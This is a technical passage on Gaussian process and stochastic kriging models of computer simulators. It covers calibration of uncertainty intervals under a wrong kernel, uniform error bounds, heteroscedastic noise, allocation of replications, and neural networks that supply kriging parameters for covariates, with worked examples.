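Bootstrapping and averaging both assume that the kernel is right for some parameter values. But a deterministic simulator computes one fixed function, which may not look like a draw from any GP in the chosen family.

Mathematicians analyse this case using the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions with a norm $\|f\|$. The norm depends on the kernel and measures how large and how wiggly a function is. The kriging prediction $m$ is the function of smallest norm that passes through all the data, and its squared norm is $\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}$. For the two runs and a length-scale of 1, the norm of $m$ is 2.02.

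Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation of Deterministic Functions*, consider an engineer who fixes everything about the kernel except its scale $\sigma$, which multiplies every standard deviation. The maximum likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n}} = \frac{\|m\|}{\sqrt n}$$

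This estimate lets the outputs affect the width of the intervals. When the output at $x=1$ is 20 instead of 2, $\hat\sigma$ is 17.3, and the interval at $x=0.5$ runs from 5.6 to 17.4. With $\sigma=1$, the same data would give an interval from 11.2 to 11.9.

Suppose first that the simulator's function has a finite norm. The prediction error at any input is then at most $\|f\|\,s_1(x)$, where $s_1$ is the standard deviation for a scale of 1. The norm of the prediction never exceeds $\|f\|$ and never falls as the engineer adds runs. The estimated scale therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while $\|f\|$ in the error bound stays constant. The ratio of the error to the stated standard deviation $\hat\sigma s_1(x)$ therefore grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$. A hundred times as many runs could make the intervals at most about ten times narrower relative to the error, which Karvonen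 and colleagues call "slowly" overconfident. This is the worst case, and their experiments suggest that the real ratio grows more slowly. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, independently reached a closely related result.

When the simulator's function is rougher than the kernel expects, the scale estimate partly compensates. Let $\alpha$ be the smoothness of the kernel's function space and $\beta$ that of the simulator's function, each roughly a number of derivatives, and let $d$ be the number of inputs. For kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, and evenly spread runs, Karvonen and colleagues show that $\hat\sigma$ behaves like $n^{(\alpha-\beta)/d-1/2}$ when $\beta$ is at most $\alpha$. With one input and $\alpha=3$, draws from the GP have a smoothness of about 2.5, for which the estimate stays roughly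 constant. If the simulator's function has smoothness 2, the estimate grows like $\sqrt n$ and widens the intervals. A fixed scale does not adjust in this way, so the intervals may become far too narrow. For functions much smoother than the kernel expects, the intervals become too wide.

These theorems describe the limit of many runs, so they give little assurance about an experiment with 20. They also leave out the length-scale. In the two-run example, estimating the scale separately for length-scales of 2, 1 and 0.5 gives standard deviations of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.89, still an elevenfold range. Estimating the length-scale by maximum likelihood can make matters worse. According to the survey in Pion and Vazquez (2025), *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Hadji and Szabó showed in 2021 that with a squared-exponential kernel this can produce 95% probability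 regions whose actual coverage falls to zero as data accumulate. The result holds for a large class of functions, and inflating the regions restores coverage under additional conditions.

Cross-validation is the main alternative to maximum likelihood. It leaves out each run in turn, predicts it from the others, and chooses the parameters that predict best. Kleijnen and Mehdad cite a 2013 study by Bachoc, which found that maximum likelihood was more biased than cross-validation when the assumed covariance was wrong. A later comparison by Petit and colleagues, which Pion and Vazquez summarize, found that the choice of kernel family often matters more than the choice between such methods of selecting parameters.

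A GP can predict accurately and still give poorly calibrated intervals. Pion and Vazquez found this when they fitted a GP with a Matérn kernel by maximum likelihood to 150 values of a standard test function and checked it on 1,500 new inputs. Using held-out errors to reshape the intervals improved the calibration without making the predictions less accurate.

### Bounds that hold at every input

Some users need a limit on the error that holds everywhere at once. A controller that keeps a robot away from obstacles, for example, may visit any state. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give such a bound for noisy data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error satisfies

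$$|f(x)-m(x)| \le \beta_n\, s(x)\ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \beta_n = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K+\bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}$$

The user must supply $B$, an upper limit on the norm $\|f\|$. $R$ limits the size of the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance that the user gives the GP. The function is fixed, so the probability comes only from the noise. For a deterministic simulator, $R$ is zero and the error is at most $B\,s(x)$ with certainty.

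Earlier bounds of this type were so wide and so hard to compute that control engineers often replaced $\beta_n$ with a constant they chose themselves, and so lost the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues tested their bound on artificial functions of known norm, using 10,000 sets of 50 noisy observations for each function. The multiplier $\beta_n$ was about 4.2 for $\delta=0.1$ and 4.9 for $\delta=0.0001$, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval at one input. The band contained the whole function every time.

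That success depends on the kernel. If a GP with a squared-exponential kernel assumes a length-scale shorter than the true one, the guarantee still holds, because the shorter length-scale gives a larger function space that contains the true function. If the assumed length-scale is too long, the guarantee fails. With an assumed length-scale of 0.5 and a true one of 0.2, 13 of 50 test functions left the band more often than $\delta=0.0001$ allows. When Fiedler and colleagues generated test functions in the more common way, as sums of kernel functions, they found no such failures, so a routine test could have missed the problem.

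They also derived a bound that allows for a wrong kernel. In the same experiment it always held, but the band's average width was about 95, which they describe as "some conservatism". A function of norm 2, the value in their illustration, must stay between −2 and 2 if the kernel variance is 1, so the band gave no useful information.

For the Matérn family, a wrong length-scale is less damaging. *Gaussian Process Regression under Computational and Epistemic Misspecification* (2023) points out that the scale and length-scale change the norm's value but not which functions have a finite norm. A wrong smoothness does change which functions have a finite norm. If the assumed smoothness is too low, the true function's norm is still finite and the usual bounds on the prediction error apply.

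The remaining difficulty is choosing $B$. The data give only a lower limit on the norm, because the prediction is the smallest-norm function that fits them. In the two-run example, $B$ must be at least 2.02. A value of 3 would limit the error at $x=0.5$ to 0.52, and a value of 10 would limit it to 1.75. Both values are compatible with the data, since adding a narrow spike between the runs raises the norm without changing the output at either run. A surprising new run can prove that $B$ was too small, but no finite number of runs can prove that it is large enough. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable value can be hard to find and suggest deriving it from knowledge of the system.

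For the tidal turbine, taking the smallest value that the data allow would have given too narrow a band. By the formula for $\hat\sigma$, that value is always $\sqrt n$ times the estimated scale, so with 20 runs the band would extend about 4.5 standard errors either side of the prediction. The output of run 21 was 6.4 standard errors away.

*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2021) avoids the norm bound $B$ by assuming instead that the function is a draw from the GP. For the usual kernels, the two assumptions are incompatible, because a draw from the GP has an infinite norm with probability 1. An engineer who wants a guarantee at every input has to choose one of them and can't verify either for the simulator.

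### Average coverage and coverage at one input

Pion and Vazquez focus on average coverage over a region because an engineer can estimate it from a test set and find that the claimed coverage is wrong. A single output can't refute the claim that a deterministic output lies in its interval with 95% probability at one particular input. The simulator returns only one value there, and no value is impossible under the GP's normal distribution.

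The test inputs must lie outside the design, because a kriging model without noise has 100% coverage at the design points. Even then, 95% coverage on the tidal map's 533 locations allows about 27 misses. Errors at neighbouring locations are correlated, so those misses could all surround the steep peak where an engineer would want the turbine.

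## What changes when the simulator is noisy?

Kriging assigns zero variance at the design points, which is wrong for a simulator with random output, such as the call centre described earlier. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010) extended kriging to such simulators in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*. They call the randomness of the simulator's own output intrinsic (aleatory) uncertainty, and the doubt about the mean response between and beyond the design points extrinsic (epistemic) uncertainty.

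In many simulators the noise also changes with the input, which statisticians call heteroscedastic noise. One example is a simulation of the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrival and service times, where each run reports the average number of customers present. If the server is busy for a share $x$ of the time and a run lasts $T$ average service times, the mean response is $x/(1-x)$ and the variance of one run's result is about $2x(1+x)/(T(1-x)^4)$. For $T = 10{,}000$, a server that is busy half the time gives a mean of 1 customer and a standard deviation of about 0.05. At 90% busy, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is about 1.8. The standard deviation rises nearly fortyfold while the mean rises ninefold, so a single noise level for all inputs would be far too high when the server is half busy and far too low when it is 90% busy.

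### The stochastic kriging model

Stochastic kriging assumes that the $j$-th run at input $x$ gives

$$Y_j(x) = \mathbf{g}(x)^\top\boldsymbol\beta + M(x) + \varepsilon_j(x)$$

The first term is the trend of universal kriging. $M(x)$ is a draw from a zero-mean GP and stays the same from run to run. The noise $\varepsilon_j(x)$ is new in every run, with mean zero and a variance $v(x)$ that can depend on $x$. The mean response $f(x)$ is the sum of the trend and $M(x)$, and an engineer would get it by averaging an unlimited number of runs at $x$.

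Each independent run at the same input is a replication. With $n_i$ replications at design point $x_i$, the engineer works with their average $\bar y_i$, whose noise has variance $v(x_i)/n_i$. Let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix of these variances. The covariance matrix of the averages is then $K+\Sigma$ instead of $K$, and the rest of the kriging derivation is the same. For an unknown constant mean, Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse give the predictor and its mean squared error as

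$$m_{SK}(x) = \hat\beta_0 + \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\Sigma)^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf{y}}-\mathbf{1}\hat\beta_0)$$

$$s^2_{SK}(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{k} + \frac{(1-\mathbf{1}^\top (K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{k})^2}{\mathbf{1}^\top (K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Extrinsic uncertainty enters through $K$ and $\mathbf{k}$, which depend on where the runs are. Intrinsic uncertainty enters only through $\Sigma$, which shrinks as the engineer adds replications. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains no noise term because the noise in past runs is uncorrelated with the mean response at $x$. If $\Sigma$ goes to zero, both formulas become those of ordinary kriging, as *Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansion for Universal Stochastic Kriging* (2024) also points out.

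### Two inputs with ten runs each

The earlier example had a known mean of zero, a kernel variance of 1, a length-scale of 1 and outputs of 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$. If each output is now the average of ten noisy runs, each with noise variance 1, then the average has noise variance 0.1.

At $x=0.5$ the weight on each average is $0.8825/(1.1+0.6065) = 0.517$, down from 0.549 without noise. The prediction falls from 1.65 to 1.55, and the variance rises from 0.030 to $1 - 2\times 0.8825\times 0.517 = 0.087$.

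At the design point $x=0$, the prediction puts weight 0.869 on the average there and 0.072 on the average at $x=1$, and its variance is 0.087. This is slightly below 0.1, the variance of the ten-run average alone, because the model also uses the prior and the runs at $x=1$. The prediction at $x=1$ is 1.81, while the average of the runs there is 2, so the fitted curve no longer passes through the data.

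The table gives the variances at $x=0.5$ for different numbers of replications. The last column is for the output of a single new run.

| Replications at each input | Variance for the mean response | Variance for one new run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.402 | 1.402 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 1.087 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 1.036 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | 1.030 |

Replications at 0 and 1 cannot reduce the variance of the mean response at the midpoint below 0.030, its value when the simulator has no noise. To reduce it further, the engineer has to run the simulator at another input.

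Ankenman, Nelson and Staum argued, using examples simple enough to solve exactly, that an analyst has to model both kinds of uncertainty. In the two-input example, suppose an engineer ignores the noise and applies ordinary kriging to the averages. The stated variance at the midpoint is 0.030, but the noise in the averages adds 0.060 to the true squared error. A nominal 95% interval for the mean response then has about 74% coverage, and at the design points the interval has zero width.

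Another engineer ignores extrinsic uncertainty, draws a straight line between the two averages and counts only the noise in them. This gives a variance of 0.05 at the midpoint, but under the GP the response bends away from the line, which adds another 0.038 to the variance of the error. Coverage is about 86%. With 1,000 replications at each input, the first engineer's coverage rises to almost 95%, but the second engineer's falls to 18%, because the intervals shrink around a line that is still wrong.

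A diagonal $\Sigma$ assumes that the noise at different inputs is independent. Simulators generate their randomness from a seed, so a simulator with a fixed seed is deterministic (Binois, Fadikar and Stevens, 2024, *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards noisy simulators*). If an engineer uses the same seeds at every input, the noise at different inputs is usually correlated and $\Sigma$ gains off-diagonal entries. With perfect correlation in the example, the variance at the midpoint rises from 0.087 to 0.138, because the errors in the two averages no longer partly cancel. But the difference between the mean responses at 0 and 1 is then known exactly, while independent seeds give it a variance of 0.16. Common seeds therefore help an engineer compare two designs but make the level of the response harder to estimate.

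### The mean response and a single new run

As with the call centre, an interval for one new run has to account for that run's noise variance, so the total variance at $x=0.5$ is $0.087 + 1 = 1.087$. The 95% interval there is −0.49 to 3.60 for a single run, compared with 0.97 to 2.13 for the mean response.

The difference also matters when an engineer tests the model. Suppose each test value is the average of ten fresh runs at one input. The gap between the prediction and this average has variance $0.087 + 0.1 = 0.187$, so a perfectly calibrated 95% interval for the mean response would contain only about 82% of the averages. An engineer who forgot the noise in the test data would wrongly conclude that the intervals were too narrow.

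The interval for one run also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling* (2022) points out that standard stochastic kriging assumes normal noise and so does not estimate that shape. Non-normal noise affects the interval for the mean response less, because the predictor is still the best linear one if the variances are right, and averages of many runs are usually close to normal.

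Waiting times often have a long upper tail. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean zero and variance 1, the usual 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 contains about 94.8% of runs. But every miss is on the upper side, so about 5.2% of waits exceed the upper limit instead of the expected 2.5%. Binois and colleagues found the same limitation in an epidemic simulator with skewed output, and they suggest modelling the quantiles directly when the tails matter, either from replications or with additional GPs.

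### Estimating the noise variance from replications

The engineer rarely knows $v(x)$. Stochastic kriging replaces it at each design point with the sample variance of the replications there,

$$S_i^2 = \frac{1}{n_i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\big(Y_j(x_i)-\bar y_i\big)^2$$

and uses $S_i^2/n_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. This adds another plug-in error to the one from the kernel parameters. With ten normal replications, the sample variance falls between 0.30 and 2.11 times the true value 95% of the time. With a hundred, the range is still 0.74 to 1.30. In the epidemic example of Binois and colleagues, a hundred replications at each input also left the variance estimates visibly imprecise.

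In the two-input example, the stated variance for the mean response at the midpoint would be 0.048 if both sample variances came out at 0.30, and 0.143 if both came out at 2.11. The correct value is 0.087. The interval for a new run is affected more. Its half-width would be 1.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, compared with a correct value of 2.0.

The prediction itself is less sensitive to errors in the sample variances. If the sample variance is 2.11 at $x=0$ and 0.30 at $x=1$, the weights at the midpoint become 0.42 and 0.61 instead of 0.52 each, and the prediction moves from 1.55 to 1.64, less than a third of its standard deviation. When the noise is normal, the sample mean and sample variance at an input are independent, so these errors do not push predictions systematically up or down. Noise with a long upper tail does bias predictions downward, because a batch of runs that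 happens to contain no very long waits has both a low average and a low sample variance, and the model gives that average too much weight.

Ankenman, Nelson and Staum recommend at least ten replications at every design point. Gramacy, in the textbook chapter *Heteroskedasticity*, objects that this can be impractical, and that estimating each variance separately wastes information if the noise changes smoothly. Separate estimates also give no value for the noise variance $v(x)$ at inputs without runs, and the interval for a new run at those inputs requires one. Ankenman and his co-authors suggest estimating it by fitting a second GP to the sample variances.

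### More replications or more inputs?

With a fixed budget of runs, an engineer has to decide how many to spend at each input. If the noise in the averages is small, the variance at $x$ is approximately

$$s^2_{SK}(x) \approx s^2(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i^2\,\frac{v(x_i)}{n_i}$$

where $s^2(x)$ and the weights $\lambda_i$ are those of noise-free kriging. For a fixed total number of runs, the sum is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $|\lambda_i|\sqrt{v(x_i)}$. An input should therefore get more replications if its noise is larger and if the prediction relies on it more. To serve a whole region, the engineer replaces $\lambda_i^2$ with its average over that region.

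Suppose the noise variance in the example is 1 at $x=0$ and 4 at $x=1$, and we have 30 runs to allocate. The rule assigns 10 runs to the first input and 20 to the second, which gives a variance of 0.111 at the midpoint. An equal split gives 0.113, and the reverse split gives 0.126. The formula is only approximate with so few runs, and the exact best split is 12 and 18, with a variance of 0.110. An equal split is a reasonable default when the noise levels differ this little, though in the queue above the standard deviations differ by a factor of almost forty.

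The rule needs the noise variances, which the engineer learns only by running the simulator, so sequential methods choose one run at a time and update the model after each. Gramacy describes a criterion that picks the run that would most reduce the average variance of the mean response over the region. Repeating an existing input is best when the noise is large enough everywhere, and the chapter gives a formula for that threshold. Gramacy considers the criterion too short-sighted because it ignores how a run will affect later choices, and the remedy is to plan a few runs ahead. In an example with one input and noise that varied across the range, looking ahead in this way used only 70 distinct inputs in 500 runs.

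Replication also reduces computation. If the kernel and noise variances are the same, a GP fitted to the average output at each input and the replication counts gives the same predictions as one fitted to every run, so the factorization involves only the distinct inputs. In Gramacy's test, with 100 inputs and up to 50 runs at each, fitting took 0.03 seconds with the averages and counts and 163 seconds with every run entered separately, and the estimated length-scales agreed.

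### Smoothing the noise variance across inputs

Heteroscedastic GP models estimate the mean response and the noise variance together. Each distinct input has its own unknown noise variance, and a second GP describes how the logarithm of that variance changes across inputs, which keeps the variance positive. In the version by Gramacy, Binois and Ludkovski, the software searches for the noise variances and the parameters of both GPs that maximize the sum of two log likelihoods. One measures how well the runs fit the mean response given the noise variances, and the other measures how well those variances fit the second GP.

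The method works even at inputs with only one run, because it estimates the noise there from that run's distance from the fitted mean and from the variances at neighbouring inputs. The second GP then gives a noise variance at any new input, which the engineer adds to the variance of the mean response.

Gramacy fits the model to 133 measurements of acceleration during a motorcycle accident, taken at 94 distinct times, 66 of which have only one measurement. A GP with constant noise makes the curve before the impact much too wiggly, probably because it treats some of the later noise as signal. The heteroscedastic model estimates little noise before the impact and much more after it, which improves both the fitted mean and the intervals. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski compared methods on a simulated inventory problem with eight inputs, using a hundred random splits into training and test runs.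 The jointly fitted model scored better on held-out runs than every other method that was practical to compute.

Binois and colleagues compared two ways to allocate 2,500 runs of the epidemic simulator, with a single input. One data set had 100 replications at each of 25 input values, and the other had one run at each of 2,500 values. The heteroscedastic model gave nearly the same results on both, but fitting it took 0.09 seconds on the replicated data and 396 seconds on the unreplicated data. The replicated data also gave a better estimate of the noise near one end of the range. Stochastic kriging could use only the replicated data.

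The jointly fitted model still treats its best estimate of the noise variance as exact, so its intervals don't include the uncertainty in that estimate. Fitting a separate GP to the sample variances at least gives a variance for the estimated log noise, which an engineer could use to widen the intervals.

### A bound that allows for estimated noise

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization*, derive a band for stochastic kriging that accounts for this doubt with a finite number of runs. The simulator runs $b$ times at each of up to $N$ design points, and the engineer may choose each point after seeing the earlier results. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality

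$$|f(x)-m(x)| \le \Lambda_n\, s(x), \qquad \Lambda_n = B + \sqrt{2\kappa\left(\gamma_n+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}$$

holds for every input $x$ and after every number $n$ of design points. Here $m$ and $s$ are the stochastic kriging prediction and standard deviation for a prior mean of zero, calculated with estimated noise variances. The estimates may not fall below a small positive floor $v_0$ that the engineer sets. As in the bound of Fiedler and colleagues, $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $f$ in the kernel's function space. The quantity $\gamma_n$ is the largest value of $\tfrac12\log\det(I+\tfrac{b}{v_0}K)$ for any $n$ inputs, and it measures how much $n$ averages could reveal about the mean response.

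The factor $\kappa$ corrects for sample variances that are too small by chance:

$$\kappa = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{b-1}{\chi^2_{b-1,\,\alpha}}\right\}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\delta}{4N}$$

The denominator is the value that a chi-squared variable with $b-1$ degrees of freedom falls below with probability $\alpha$. For 20 design points and $\delta=0.05$, $\kappa$ is about 1.6 million with two replications at each point, 8.8 with ten and 2.1 with fifty. If the engineer knew the noise variances, $\kappa$ would be 1.

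The theorem assumes that the kernel and its parameters are known, that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, and that the noise is normal with a variance between two positive limits. The engineer doesn't need to know those limits, but does need a value for $B$. The proof relies on normality because it uses the chi-squared distribution of the sample variance and its independence from the sample mean. Neither property holds exactly for a simulator with skewed waiting times.

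The band can be very wide. In the two-input example, when inputs lie between 0 and 1, $B=3$, $\delta=0.05$, the floor is 1 and both sample variances equal 1, $\kappa$ is 4.9 and $\Lambda_2$ is 10.6. The band at the midpoint is then ±3.1. With a kernel variance of 1, a norm of at most 3 already limits the response to between −3 and 3, so the band adds almost no information. Even with known noise variances, the band would be ±1.9, compared with ±0.58 for the ordinary 95% interval at a single input.

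Wang and colleagues use the bound mainly to design a search for the best input. With a total budget of $T$ runs, $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $T^{2/(b-1)}$ if $b$ is fixed, but stays bounded if $b$ grows like $\log T$. Using more replications than that leaves too few runs for new inputs. They compared their search with three established methods on six test problems. Their search had the smallest average gap to the true optimum on all six at budgets from about 4,900 runs to the largest tested, about 22,000. The experiments did not measure how often the band contained the mean response.

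## How can neural networks supply the parameters of stochastic kriging?

A call-centre manager who learns today's arrival rate at nine o'clock may need to choose a staffing level a minute later, but simulating the options at that rate could take hours. Stochastic kriging alone is too slow here because its formulas need replications run under today's conditions. An engineer can instead run the simulator in advance under many possible conditions and train neural networks to predict the quantities stochastic kriging would need under new conditions.

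### Simulating before the question arrives

Hong and Jiang (2019) named this approach in *Offline Simulation Online Application*. One of their examples is a daily J. P. Morgan report that has to combine the risks of all trading desks within 15 minutes of the market's close. The risks depend on closing prices, which nobody knows beforehand. Hong and Jiang call such a quantity a covariate because the engineer observes it but does not choose it, unlike a decision variable such as a staffing level. In the offline stage, she runs the simulator at many covariate values and fits a predictive model. In the online stage, she enters the observed covariate into the model and gets the answer.

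The approach assumes that the engineer knows the covariate's possible values, though not which one will occur. Hong and Jiang also warn that the covariate cannot have too many dimensions, or at least too many that matter, because the number of runs is limited.

The simplest model treats the covariate as one more input to kriging. *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling* already allowed for this, since its inputs can be decisions or environmental variables outside the engineer's control. But the covariance matrix can become too large. With 70,000 covariate values and 43 decisions simulated at each, it has three million rows and nine trillion entries. If there are few possible decisions, the engineer can fit a separate stochastic kriging model over the covariate for each one, as *Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Kriging-Assisted Simulation with Random Covariates* (2022) does. That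 does not work for a decision that varies continuously.

### Training the networks

Zhang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network-Assisted Simulation Optimization with Covariates*, keep kriging for the decision and use neural networks for the covariate. Write $x$ for the decision and $z$ for the covariate. Their model for the $j$-th run is

$$Y_j(x;z) = \mathbf{g}(x)^\top\boldsymbol\beta(z) + M(x;z) + \varepsilon_j(x;z)$$

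This is the stochastic kriging model with every part now depending on $z$. The deviation $M(x;z)$ is a GP over decisions, with covariance

$$\text{Cov}\big(M(x;z),\,M(x';z)\big) = \tau^2(z)\,e^{-\gamma(z)\|x-x'\|^2}$$

Here $\tau^2(z)$ is the process variance, and $\gamma(z)$ sets how fast correlation decays between decisions. It equals $1/(2\ell^2)$ for a length-scale $\ell$.

The engineer first chooses $N$ covariate values $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and $n$ decisions to use with every covariate value. At each combination she runs the simulator several times and records the average and sample variance of the outputs.

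Three networks then take $z$ as input and return $\boldsymbol\beta(z)$, $\tau^2(z)$ and $\gamma(z)$. For any setting of the network weights, each training covariate $z_i$ has an ordinary stochastic kriging log likelihood:

$$\log L_i = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{r}_i^\top C_i^{-1}\mathbf{r}_i - \tfrac12\log\det C_i - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}_i = \bar{\mathbf{y}}_i - G\boldsymbol\beta(z_i)$ holds the differences between the averages and the trend. The matrix $C_i$ is the process covariance at $z_i$ plus the diagonal matrix of estimated noise variances. Training adjusts the weights of all three networks together to maximize the average of $\log L_i$ over the $N$ covariates.

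These networks alone are not enough for a prediction, because kriging predicts by weighting the observed averages and there are no runs to average at a new covariate. Zhang and colleagues therefore train further networks by least squares to predict from $z$ the average output and noise variance at each of the $n$ decisions.

Sharing networks across covariates has a statistical advantage. The two runs in the earlier example barely favoured a length-scale of 1 over 0.5, with a likelihood ratio of 0.63. If twenty similar covariates had the same length-scale and each gave that ratio, the data would be about 10,000 times less likely under 0.5 than under 1. A network also averages out much of the error in the sample variances if the noise changes smoothly with the covariate.

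The method requires a fixed set of decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't easily choose its runs one at a time, because every covariate must have the same design points.

### The predictor and its implied interval

Let hats mark the networks' outputs at an observed covariate $z$. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{y}}(z)$ holds the predicted averages, $\hat\Sigma_z$ the predicted noise variances of those averages, and $\hat K_z$ and $\hat{\mathbf{k}}_z$ the covariances computed from $\hat\tau^2(z)$ and $\hat\gamma(z)$. The predictor is

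$$\hat f(x;z) = \mathbf{g}(x)^\top\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}(z) + \hat{\mathbf{k}}_z^\top\big(\hat K_z+\hat\Sigma_z\big)^{-1}\big(\hat{\mathbf{y}}(z) - G\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}(z)\big)$$

The matrix to invert has only $n$ rows, no matter how many covariates were used in training. Once it is inverted, the predicted response is an explicit function of $x$, so a program can quickly search for the best decision.

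The 2021 paper gives this predictor but no variance, since its aim is to find good decisions. Inserting the same outputs in the stochastic kriging formula gives

$$\hat s^2(x;z) = \hat\tau^2(z) - \hat{\mathbf{k}}_z^\top\big(\hat K_z+\hat\Sigma_z\big)^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{k}}_z$$

and a nominal 95% interval for the mean response of $\hat f(x;z) \pm 1.96\,\hat s(x;z)$. There is no extra term for the trend, because the formula treats $\hat{\boldsymbol\beta}(z)$ as the true coefficients. For a single new run, the engineer has to interpolate the noise variance, because the networks return it only at the $n$ design points.

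Suppose that for some new covariate the networks return the same numbers as in the earlier example, which had ten runs at each of two inputs. The interval midway between the two decisions is again 0.97 to 2.13, as if the engineer had made 20 runs under today's conditions, although she has made none.

As in ordinary kriging, the variance does not depend on the averages, so an error in the network that predicts them shifts the centre of the interval but does not change its width.

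### Three products and 100,000 covariates

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a newsvendor problem. A retailer orders three products before knowing the demand for them and gets a small salvage value for each unsold unit. Demand for each product is normally distributed. The covariate has twelve dimensions, four for each product: a mean demand between 8 and 13, a demand variance between 1 and 6, a price between 1.1 and 1.6, and a salvage value between 0.1 and 0.6. A textbook formula gives the optimal order, so the correct answers are known.

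They took ten evenly spaced values in each dimension, picked about 100,000 of the $10^{12}$ combinations at random, and used 70% of these for training and 30% for testing. For the kriging method, they simulated order quantities from 1 to 22 in steps of 0.5, with ten replications at each. They compared this method with a much simpler one, a single network trained to map the covariate directly to the optimal order quantity.

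| | Direct prediction of the order | Kriging with network parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the order | 0.0015 | 0.31 |
| Error as a share of the variation in optimal orders | 0.04% | 7.5% |
| Training time | 10 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Time per new covariate | 0.024 milliseconds | 0.67 milliseconds |

The squared error is a sum over the three products, so a typical error is about 0.3 units per product for kriging and 0.02 for direct prediction. Neither would cost the retailer much, because expected profit is flat near its peak. An error of 0.3 units lowers expected profit by roughly 0.01 per product, less than 1% of the price of one unit.

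Zhang and colleagues attribute the direct network's advantage to the large offline dataset, and suggest that the kriging method would hold up better with less data. The experiment does not test that. The comparison is also uneven, because the direct network learned from optimal orders that the method assumes to be free of simulation error, while the kriging networks learned from noisy averages of ten runs. Kriging does return the whole predicted profit curve, which helps a retailer see how a smaller order would affect profit.

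For deciding whether to trust a prediction, how the methods are scored matters more than how they rank. If the predicted profit at some covariate is too high by 2 at every order quantity, the best order is unchanged and the decision error is zero, yet an interval with a half-width of 0.5 around the prediction misses the true profit at every order. The table therefore contains no evidence about coverage. Hong and Jiang similarly observe that a model used for real-time decisions may need accuracy mostly where it changes the choice.

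The test was also easy, despite its twelve dimensions, because each product's optimal order depends only on its own four values, which have 10,000 possible combinations. With 70,000 training covariates, each combination occurs about seven times on average for each product, so for any one product the training data almost always contain the exact conditions of a test case. The simulator was also fast enough to generate a large training set. Even one product's 43 order quantities, with ten runs at each of 70,000 covariates, come to 30 million outputs. An engineer with a slow simulator would have far fewer covariates, with much larger gaps between them.

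### Theory in the journal version

In *Machine Learning-Assisted Stochastic Kriging Metamodel for Offline Simulation Online Application*, Zhang, He and colleagues extend the method to machine-learning models other than neural networks. They also analyse the mean squared error and the uncertainty quantification, which the 2021 paper left for later, and show that the method is consistent and asymptotically valid. Consistency normally means that the prediction approaches the true mean response as the amount of offline simulation grows. Asymptotic validity means that the coverage of the intervals approaches the stated probability in the same limit.

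These results address one obvious concern about putting network outputs into a formula designed for real runs, that the intervals might be wrong however much the engineer simulates. Like other limit theorems, they give little assurance about one particular training set. Unless the engineer makes strong assumptions about how the response continues beyond the data, more simulation helps only at covariates that the sampling eventually surrounds.

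### An unfamiliar covariate need not widen the interval

The variance formula contains the distances between decisions, $\|x-x'\|$, but no distance between the new covariate and the training covariates. The training covariates affect the variance only through the network weights.

Kriging over the decision and covariate together makes the standard deviation grow as the covariate moves away from the data. Suppose all 20 runs of the example were made at one covariate value, and the kernel multiplies the correlation between decisions by a correlation between covariates with its own length-scale. The standard deviation midway between the two decisions is 0.30 at that covariate, 0.81 one length-scale away, and 0.99 two length-scales away, almost the prior value of 1. When networks supply the parameters, the standard deviation depends on their outputs and need not grow with distance from the data.

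Zhang and colleagues use networks with the tanh activation function, so each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1 and levels off as its input grows. Far outside the training range, the networks' outputs therefore usually level off too, and so does the width of the interval, at a value that nothing in the training controls. With other activation functions, the outputs may continue in a straight line, in which case the width may rise or fall.

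This could go badly wrong in the single-server queue. Suppose the covariate is the share of time the server is busy, and the training covariates run from 0.5 to 0.8, where the mean number of customers rises from 1 to 4. At 0.95 the true mean is 19, but a network that has levelled off might predict 5. If the other networks return about the same process variance and noise as at 0.8, the interval will be about as narrow as it was there and will miss the true mean, which is 14 customers above the prediction.

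The method makes conflicting assumptions about the deviations $M(\cdot\,;z)$ at different covariates. Adding up the log likelihoods of the training covariates gives the correct joint likelihood only if these deviations are independent. If they are, runs at other covariates carry no information about the deviation at a new one, and the correct variance there is the whole of $\tau^2(z)$, a standard deviation of 1 in the example instead of 0.30. Using a network to predict the averages makes sense only if the deviations change smoothly with the covariate. The real uncertainty then depends on how smoothly they change and how far away the nearest training covariates are, and the model has no parameter for this.

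The formula replaces that uncertainty with $\hat\Sigma_z$, the noise of ten hypothetical runs. Suppose the kriging parameters are right and the network's two predicted averages share the same normally distributed error, independent of the response. The interval is 0.97 to 2.13 in every row below.

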